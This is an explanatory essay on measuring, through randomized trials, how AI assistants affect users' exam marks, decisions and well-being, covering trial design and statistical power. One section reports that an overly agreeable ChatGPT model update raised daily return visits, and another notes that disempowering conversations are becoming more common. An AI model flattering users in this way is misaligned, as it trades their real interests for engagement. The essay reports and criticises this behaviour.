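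Even a well-timed rating doesn't measure what the assistant changed. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave some patients access to a chatbot around a doctor's visit. Of those who used it, 84% called it very helpful. Yet patients with access were less satisfied with the visit than patients without access, and rated communication with the doctor as less smooth. The chatbot may have raised their expectations. The paper treats these survey results as suggestive, but they illustrate why a developer should compare the later answers of randomly assigned groups instead of asking users whether the assistant helped.

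### Luck, memory and regret

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even if the result was luck. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, asked 692 people to judge a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation. The operation would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants who read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision 1.81 on average, while those who read that it had failed rated it 0.45. The bias appeared even among people who said the outcome shouldn't count.

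Luck is a serious problem for a single rating, because an assistant could lose marks for good advice that turned out badly or gain them for a reckless tip that paid off. It matters less when a developer compares two large, randomly assigned groups of users, because both should have about the same luck. Anderson and colleagues propose using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated them.

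Averages can also hide rare disasters. With the ratings above, a treatment that killed 8% of patients would score only 0.11 points less than one that always worked. If patients gave the ratings themselves, the difference could disappear, because those who died couldn't give a rating.

Users may also forget what the assistant contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes alone. A week later, they tried to remember which ideas were their own. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of answering correctly were 95% lower than when the participant had done both. Someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would then be right about 31% of the time. Participants also overestimated how well they remembered.

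Advice often works this way, with the assistant making a suggestion and the user turning it into a plan. Months later, the user may take credit for the assistant's good idea or blame the assistant for her own bad one. A developer can reduce these mistakes by showing her the original conversation before she rates it. People also probably remember advice about leaving a partner better than ideas for reducing plastic waste, one of the topics in the experiment.

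Asking users about regret seems to get closer to the counterfactual, because they compare what happened with what might have happened, though they can only imagine the alternative, as Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Before You Scroll Again*. They also cite research showing that people regret actions more in the short run and inaction more in the long run. An assistant that encourages people to take risks could therefore get worse regret ratings than a cautious one after a month but better ratings after ten years.

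In one study, 21 people answered questions after 1,445 social media sessions. Their regret depended much more on whether they had stayed longer than they intended than on how long they had stayed. Regret is therefore easier to interpret if researchers know what the user was trying to do. They should record this before the session, because someone who feels bad about an hour of scrolling may wrongly remember planning to spend only ten minutes.

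People also get used to what they have chosen, which can make good and bad advice look alike. Some evidence on this comes from medical decision aids, which explain the options to patients before they choose a treatment. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* combines trials of such aids. Right after using an aid, patients felt 0.29 standard deviations less conflicted about their decision than patients without one. One to six months later, the difference was 0.11 and no longer statistically significant, though far fewer trials measured it then. *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids* found no significant difference in later regret among women considering breast reconstruction, although the aids improved their knowledge in some of the trials it reviewed. Patients without an aid may have made equally good choices, or made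 worse ones and come to terms with them.

Ratings don't always fade when users are asked again later. In the breakup trial by Menzel and colleagues, 62% of people who had used the chatbot reported a sudden insight on the day, compared with 19% of the control group. A week later, the figures among those who replied were 56% and 23%. But a reported insight shows only that the user believes she had one, so it is weaker evidence than her lower distress.

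### Advice about a career

Career advice combines most of these problems. Nobody can look up which job is right for someone, and how much that person values money, free time and interesting work may change with age. A simulation can describe a plausible future in each job, but checking it would take years.

Liang and colleagues prove that if researchers stop watching after N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference in utility, where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If each step is a month and each month counts 1% less than the last, the error after a one-year follow-up could be as much as 0.99¹³, or about 88%, of that difference. This is the worst case, but a person's first year in a new job, for example, may well be a poor guide to the next ten.

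One compromise is to ask people other than the user to think ahead. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters ranked anonymous pieces of advice after imagining that the person followed each one consistently for the next few months. The raters weren't in the conversation, so the adviser couldn't flatter them. But they still had to guess the result, and bad advice that sounded confident could persuade them too.

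Real outcomes are more informative if chance influences the decision. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) had people toss a coin when they were struggling with a decision, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. People whose toss came up "change" were more likely to make a change. Six months later, they were happier and more satisfied with their decision than people whose toss came up "no change". Levitt's 2016 working paper also found that people who made a change, whatever the result of their toss, were happier later, but selection could explain that.

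A developer could use the same idea when an assistant has two equally defensible suggestions. With users' consent, the developer could randomize which suggestion the assistant presents first, then compare how the two groups say their lives are going months later. Like Levitt's results, these would apply only to people who were already undecided. The groups would also have to be large, since many users would make the same choice regardless of the order.

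## How could a developer or an independent body run such an evaluation?

A developer could learn how its assistant affects exam marks by randomly assigning thousands of students to different versions and comparing their marks. The statistics are standard, but the effects are probably small, students can open a rival assistant at any time, and the developer may replace the model before the marks arrive. An independent body would face the same problems with less control over the product.

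### A trial of a study assistant

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its assistant should give students answers on request or make them attempt each problem first. A trial could compare these two policies among students who will all sit the same mathematics exam in three months:

1. The researchers publish a plan that names the outcome (the exam mark), its date, the analysis and the smallest difference that would change the developer's decision.
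2. Students agree to take part and to let the exam board share their marks. They say what they want from the assistant and take a short test without it.
3. A computer randomly assigns each student's account to one policy for the whole term.
4. After two weeks, the students answer a short survey and take another test without AI.
5. After the exam, the researchers compare the average marks of everyone assigned to each policy, however much they used the assistant.

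The computer assigns students rather than conversations because each student gets only one exam mark. If a student received hints on Monday and answers on Tuesday, her mark would reflect both. METR could assign its programmers' tasks individually because each task had its own finishing time. It notes that assigning programmers instead of tasks would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but would discourage more people from joining and make effects harder to detect.

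*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming one main outcome in advance. Otherwise, researchers who measured marks, confidence and study time could report whichever result favoured the product.

The comparison in the last step is an *intention-to-treat* analysis, so it includes students who stop using the assistant, as some will because they find the hints annoying. If the researchers dropped these students, the hints group would contain a larger share of patient, keen students and would look better than it should. The early survey and test let the developer check possible surrogates for the exam mark, so that later trials can be shorter.

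Schools in England have run smaller trials with several of these features. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), science students took a 30-minute test before an outside platform randomly assigned them to an AI tutor called Medly or a control group. Neither their teachers nor the researchers controlled the assignment. The trials lasted four weeks and covered revision of topics already taught.

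For an assistant that gives money advice, the outcome could be a user's savings minus her debts a year later, taken from bank records with her permission. Measuring savings alone would be misleading, because someone who follows good advice to pay off a credit card has less in the bank afterwards.

### How many users?

For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

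n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

users, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 20, an effect of one mark is 0.05 standard deviations, and each group needs about 6,300 students.

Effects this small are plausible. The two-year trial in Tennessee found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in which 572 students in Nottingham studied some Esperanto with or without ChatGPT. Compared with students who could only browse the web, those with unrestricted access to ChatGPT scored 0.04 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, and those who also got advice on how to learn with it scored 0.12 lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. With roughly 190 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects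 of about 0.29 or larger.

The required number rises steeply if assignment changes only some people's use. Suppose using the assistant raises marks by 0.05 standard deviations:

| Difference in use between the groups | Difference in average marks (standard deviations) | Students needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 60 percentage points | 0.03 | 17,400 |
| 20 percentage points | 0.01 | 157,000 |

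A large developer has enough users for even the last row. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so two groups of 157,000 would be less than 0.04% of them. Getting permission to see that many people's exam marks would be much harder than finding the users.

Most researchers run smaller studies. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 studies of how AI affects people's performance. The median study had 110 participants. A study of that size with two equal groups can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger.

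It would be a mistake here to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4, as the guidelines suggest for fields with no earlier results. A trial designed to detect an effect of 0.3 has about 174 people in each group and only about an 8% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05. The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims, which would raise the 6,300 to about 10,700, though they allow a looser standard for very large trials with published plans.

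Adjusting for starting marks can reduce the number of students needed. If the starting test has a correlation of 0.7 with the exam, the adjustment removes about half of the random variation, and 3,200 students in each group would be enough.

### Choosing what to compare

The trial above compares two versions of an assistant. Other designs answer different questions:

| Design | What chance determines | Question it answers |
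|---|---|---|
| Assignment between versions | Which version a user gets | Which version leaves users better off? |
| Long holdout | Whether a user gets the changes made over a year or more | Have those changes, taken together, helped? |
| Delayed access | Whether a user gets the assistant now or later | Does having it help during the delay? |
| Encouragement design | Whether a user gets an invitation or incentive | Does it help people who use it because of the invitation? |

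Comparing two versions of an assistant is the easiest, because every participant still gets one. But if the version that gives answers lowers marks by 3 points and the version that gives hints lowers them by 1, the trial will show only that hints are 2 points better, not that both versions lower marks.

In a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users stays on an older version or goes without a feature for a long time. This avoids two errors that Huang and colleagues describe in short experiments. People may use a feature more at first because it is new, or they may need time to learn how to benefit from it. Companies seldom run long experiments because they tie up users and delay other changes. Holding back a whole new model would also mean running an outdated system and leaving some users with faults the developer has already fixed. Holding back one feature, such as memory of past conversations,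 takes fewer resources and is easier to justify.

Delayed access suits a product that people can't get elsewhere, such as a new tutor for one school system. The comparison ends when the second group gets the product, so a one-term delay is too short to measure the effect after two years. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often launch products in stages anyway. Choosing at random who goes first would add little to the cost.

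An *encouragement design* randomises an invitation or incentive, such as a free subscription. Suppose 70% of invited students use the assistant, compared with 50% of the others, and the invited group's average mark is 0.2 points higher. If the invitation affects marks only by changing use, the effect on students who used the assistant because of it is

0.2 ÷ (0.70 − 0.50) = 1 mark

The result doesn't apply to students who would have used the assistant anyway or who ignored the invitation. The calculation also fails if the invitation affects outcomes other than by getting students to use the assistant. For example, a weekly reminder might prompt students to open their textbooks, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute any resulting improvement to the assistant.

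Evaluators cannot feasibly withhold AI from a control group whose members can easily use another assistant. Estonia is giving secondary school students versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that guide them towards solutions. According to Eesti Elu, one of the organisers said that competing with the tools students already use at home would be "a pointless effort". A control group in such a country could still use other chatbots, so it would show only what students do without the school's version. That would help a ministry decide whether to pay for that version, but it would not help a parent decide whether to ban chatbots.

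For similar reasons, *Cyborg evals* and *We need to get serious about uplift studies* propose comparing users of the current generation of models with users of the next. This measures the effect of moving to a newer model, but not the effect of using AI at all. To estimate the second effect, researchers can pay people to give up assistants for a while, as Zhao and colleagues did, although keen users may refuse.

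### Rival assistants, missing marks and different users

Some students in the hints group will get answers by pasting their homework into another chatbot. This *contamination* makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the measured effect. But students would do the same after a real launch, so a developer choosing between the policies needs a result that includes it. Giving hints may be good teaching and still raise few marks if impatient students go to a rival chatbot for answers.

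The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested restricting laptops, blocking websites and offering an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to breaking the rules. Some of the experts would then exclude those who admit it. Excluding them is risky because rule-breakers differ from other participants, so removing them partly undoes the random assignment. It is safer to ask both groups which assistants they used, keep everyone in the main analysis and use the answers to interpret the result.

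Classmates may also share what the assistant tells them. Assigning whole classes to the same group reduces this problem but requires more students, because classmates resemble each other. If classes have 25 students and a tenth of the variation in marks is between classes, the number of students needed rises by a factor of 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, to about 21,400 in each group.

Missing marks can produce an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose hints make no difference to marks but discourage 5% of the students given them from sitting the exam, and these students would have scored 20 marks below average. The average of those who remain rises by about 1 mark, which is the effect the trial was designed to detect. Official records help because students don't have to answer a survey, but they don't include marks for students who missed the exam. The researchers could instead choose an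 outcome that can be recorded for every student, such as whether they have passed by a certain date.

An average can also hide harm to some users, as in the Kenyan trial of business advice. To detect a difference of 0.05 between the effects on two halves of the students, a trial needs about 25,000 people in each group, about four times as many as it needs to detect an average effect of 0.05. The effects on the two halves in Kenya differed by 0.28, which would take only about 800 people in each group to detect. The plan should name one or two such comparisons in advance. For a study assistant, a sensible choice would be to compare students with low and high starting marks.

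### Consent and linked records

The developer knows which version each student used and the exam board knows the student's mark, but neither needs to see the other's data. An independent body could keep the list that matches accounts with exam numbers, receive both sets of records under study numbers, and delete the list once it has joined the records.

Researchers should ask students for permission before assigning them to groups. If they wait until after the exam, students who did badly may refuse, and more of them may be in one group than the other. Asking first means refusals affect both groups equally, although the result then applies only to the kind of student who agrees.

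The guidelines recommend separate permission for each use of the data, so a student could share her marks without sharing her conversations. Promises about later use matter too. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that Estonia's agreement forbids the technology companies from training models on student data and requires them to store it in specified data centres. Anderson and colleagues respond to the objection that long-term measurement invites surveillance. They point out that companies already optimise their products for engagement and retention, which can shape users' lives without anyone checking how.

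### Models that change before the exam

A model can change unannounced during a trial. An expert in Paskov and colleagues' study noticed that what appeared to be the same model had begun refusing more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. A developer could freeze one version until the trial ends, so that the results apply to that version alone, but it may be obsolete by then. The developer could instead update the model for both groups at the same time. The comparison would still be fair, but it would measure the effect of using a changing product.

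Moving both groups to each new model works well if the trial tests a policy that the developer can apply to every model, such as whether to give answers or hints, or whether to challenge a user who seems to be wrong. The instruction that separates the groups stays the same. OpenAI's study mode, which guides students through problems, is largely a set of written instructions to the model, so a developer could test it this way.

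*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), the largest example so far, covers 7,200 students in 55 STEM classes over three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Each instructor designed an AI tool for their class, with technical support from the researchers. The study found that the tools improved learning, based on the classes that didn't allow AI in exams. The result supports letting instructors design the tools, but because the tools varied so much, it doesn't identify which feature helped.

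A policy can also have different effects on different models. Hints from a model that often makes mistakes may confuse students, while a better model might give hints so complete that they amount to answers. The researchers should therefore check a sample of conversations after each update to make sure the two policies still differ. They could also repeat the trial with new students each term. They would need about 12,600 students in each group each term to detect a fall in the effect from 0.05 to zero between two terms, so small changes would be hard to confirm. Anderson and colleagues propose rerunning well-being tests after every major update, which is cheaper. Those tests would detect whether a new model agrees with users more readily, but not whether users' lives have changed.

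### What developers say they optimise and what they publish

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI said that users spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. It also argued that its interests match its users', because people ChatGPT helps will want to keep subscribing. But subscriptions, like return visits, are a good sign only if users can tell whether the assistant is helping.

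OpenAI's internal targets have focused on usage. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that in tests, the overly agreeable GPT-4o update made people more likely to come back each day. In October 2025, after OpenAI had released a safer model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

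A developer with such a goal has a reason not to run the trial described above, or not to publish the results. Hints might raise marks but reduce daily use, and the company would then have to choose publicly between higher marks and more use.

Still, OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from a randomised trial of study mode with more than 300 college students. Students given study mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than students who used ordinary online resources, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had reduced study time. OpenAI analysed all students in the groups they were assigned to, which is good practice. However, the control group had no AI, so the trial doesn't show whether study mode is better than ordinary ChatGPT, the alternative most of its users have. The students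 took each exam after a study session of about 40 minutes, and OpenAI itself says that what matters is whether the gains last.

To find out, it is developing a Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford University. Much of the suite consists of automated graders that read conversations and score qualities such as persistence and the quality of teaching. A commentator at Durham University was suspicious of a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. That suspicion is reasonable for the automated scores, because they are surrogates and nobody has yet shown that they predict exam results. But the suite also includes established third-party tests and can add exam marks where schools provide them.

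The trial in Estonia, whose results are not yet out, should be a much better test. OpenAI says the research there will involve nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months, and Apolitical reports that the trial combines their conversations with standardised tests. It could detect an effect of about 0.04 standard deviations if it assigned 10,000 students individually to each of two groups, or about 0.07 if it assigned whole classes like those in the earlier example.

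Google published a classroom trial of LearnLM, its family of models for teaching, in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Researchers randomly assigned 165 students at five British schools to tutoring or a control group. Human tutors taught some sessions and supervised LearnLM in others. A simple comparison of the 74 tutored students with the 91 others could reliably detect only effects of about 0.44 standard deviations or larger, so the trial is too small to find the modest gains that longer studies suggest.

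Anthropic has published more about how people use Claude and what they think of it. Anthropic (June 2026) linked survey answers to usage records and found that people who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Nobody has compared these expectations with their later pay. In another survey, users reported being "substantially more productive" on average, but Anthropic acknowledged that active users who answer surveys may be more likely to report benefits. Anthropic also reports that potentially disempowering conversations have become more common.

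### Access for outside researchers

Independent researchers can rarely assign users to different versions of a commercial assistant or see how much people use it, but some developers have begun to share data. Stanford (2025) announced that OpenAI would give the university's education researchers data from real classrooms so they can study how ChatGPT affects students. In *A consequential moment for AI and education*, OpenAI describes a wider research network whose projects are meant to continue across model releases.

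Anthropic has tested a different arrangement with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and received summary findings that protected users' privacy. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results. Anthropic reviewed their drafts for accuracy and asked for some corrections to descriptions of its method, but the conclusions are the researchers' own, and it has released the data they received. Letting outsiders choose the questions is an improvement on relying on a company's own reports. But conversations from two months can't show what happened to users afterwards, and the studies didn't randomly assign users to different conditions.

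To measure outcomes, an outside body would need to assign users to groups at random and have the developer carry out the assignments. The body would hold the list of assignments, collect the exam marks and publish the result whatever it was. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can secure the right to publish, but researchers who depend on a developer for access may struggle to negotiate one. Under the guidelines, researchers should also disclose any support from the company whose product they test, including free use of its models.

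Without a developer's help, an independent body could still randomise free subscriptions and ask schools for students' marks. It could also build its own study assistant on a commercial model, as Bastani and colleagues did in Turkey, and write the instructions for each group itself. It would then fully control the policy and the data, but it would have to recruit every student, and they might use its assistant less than the one already on their phones.
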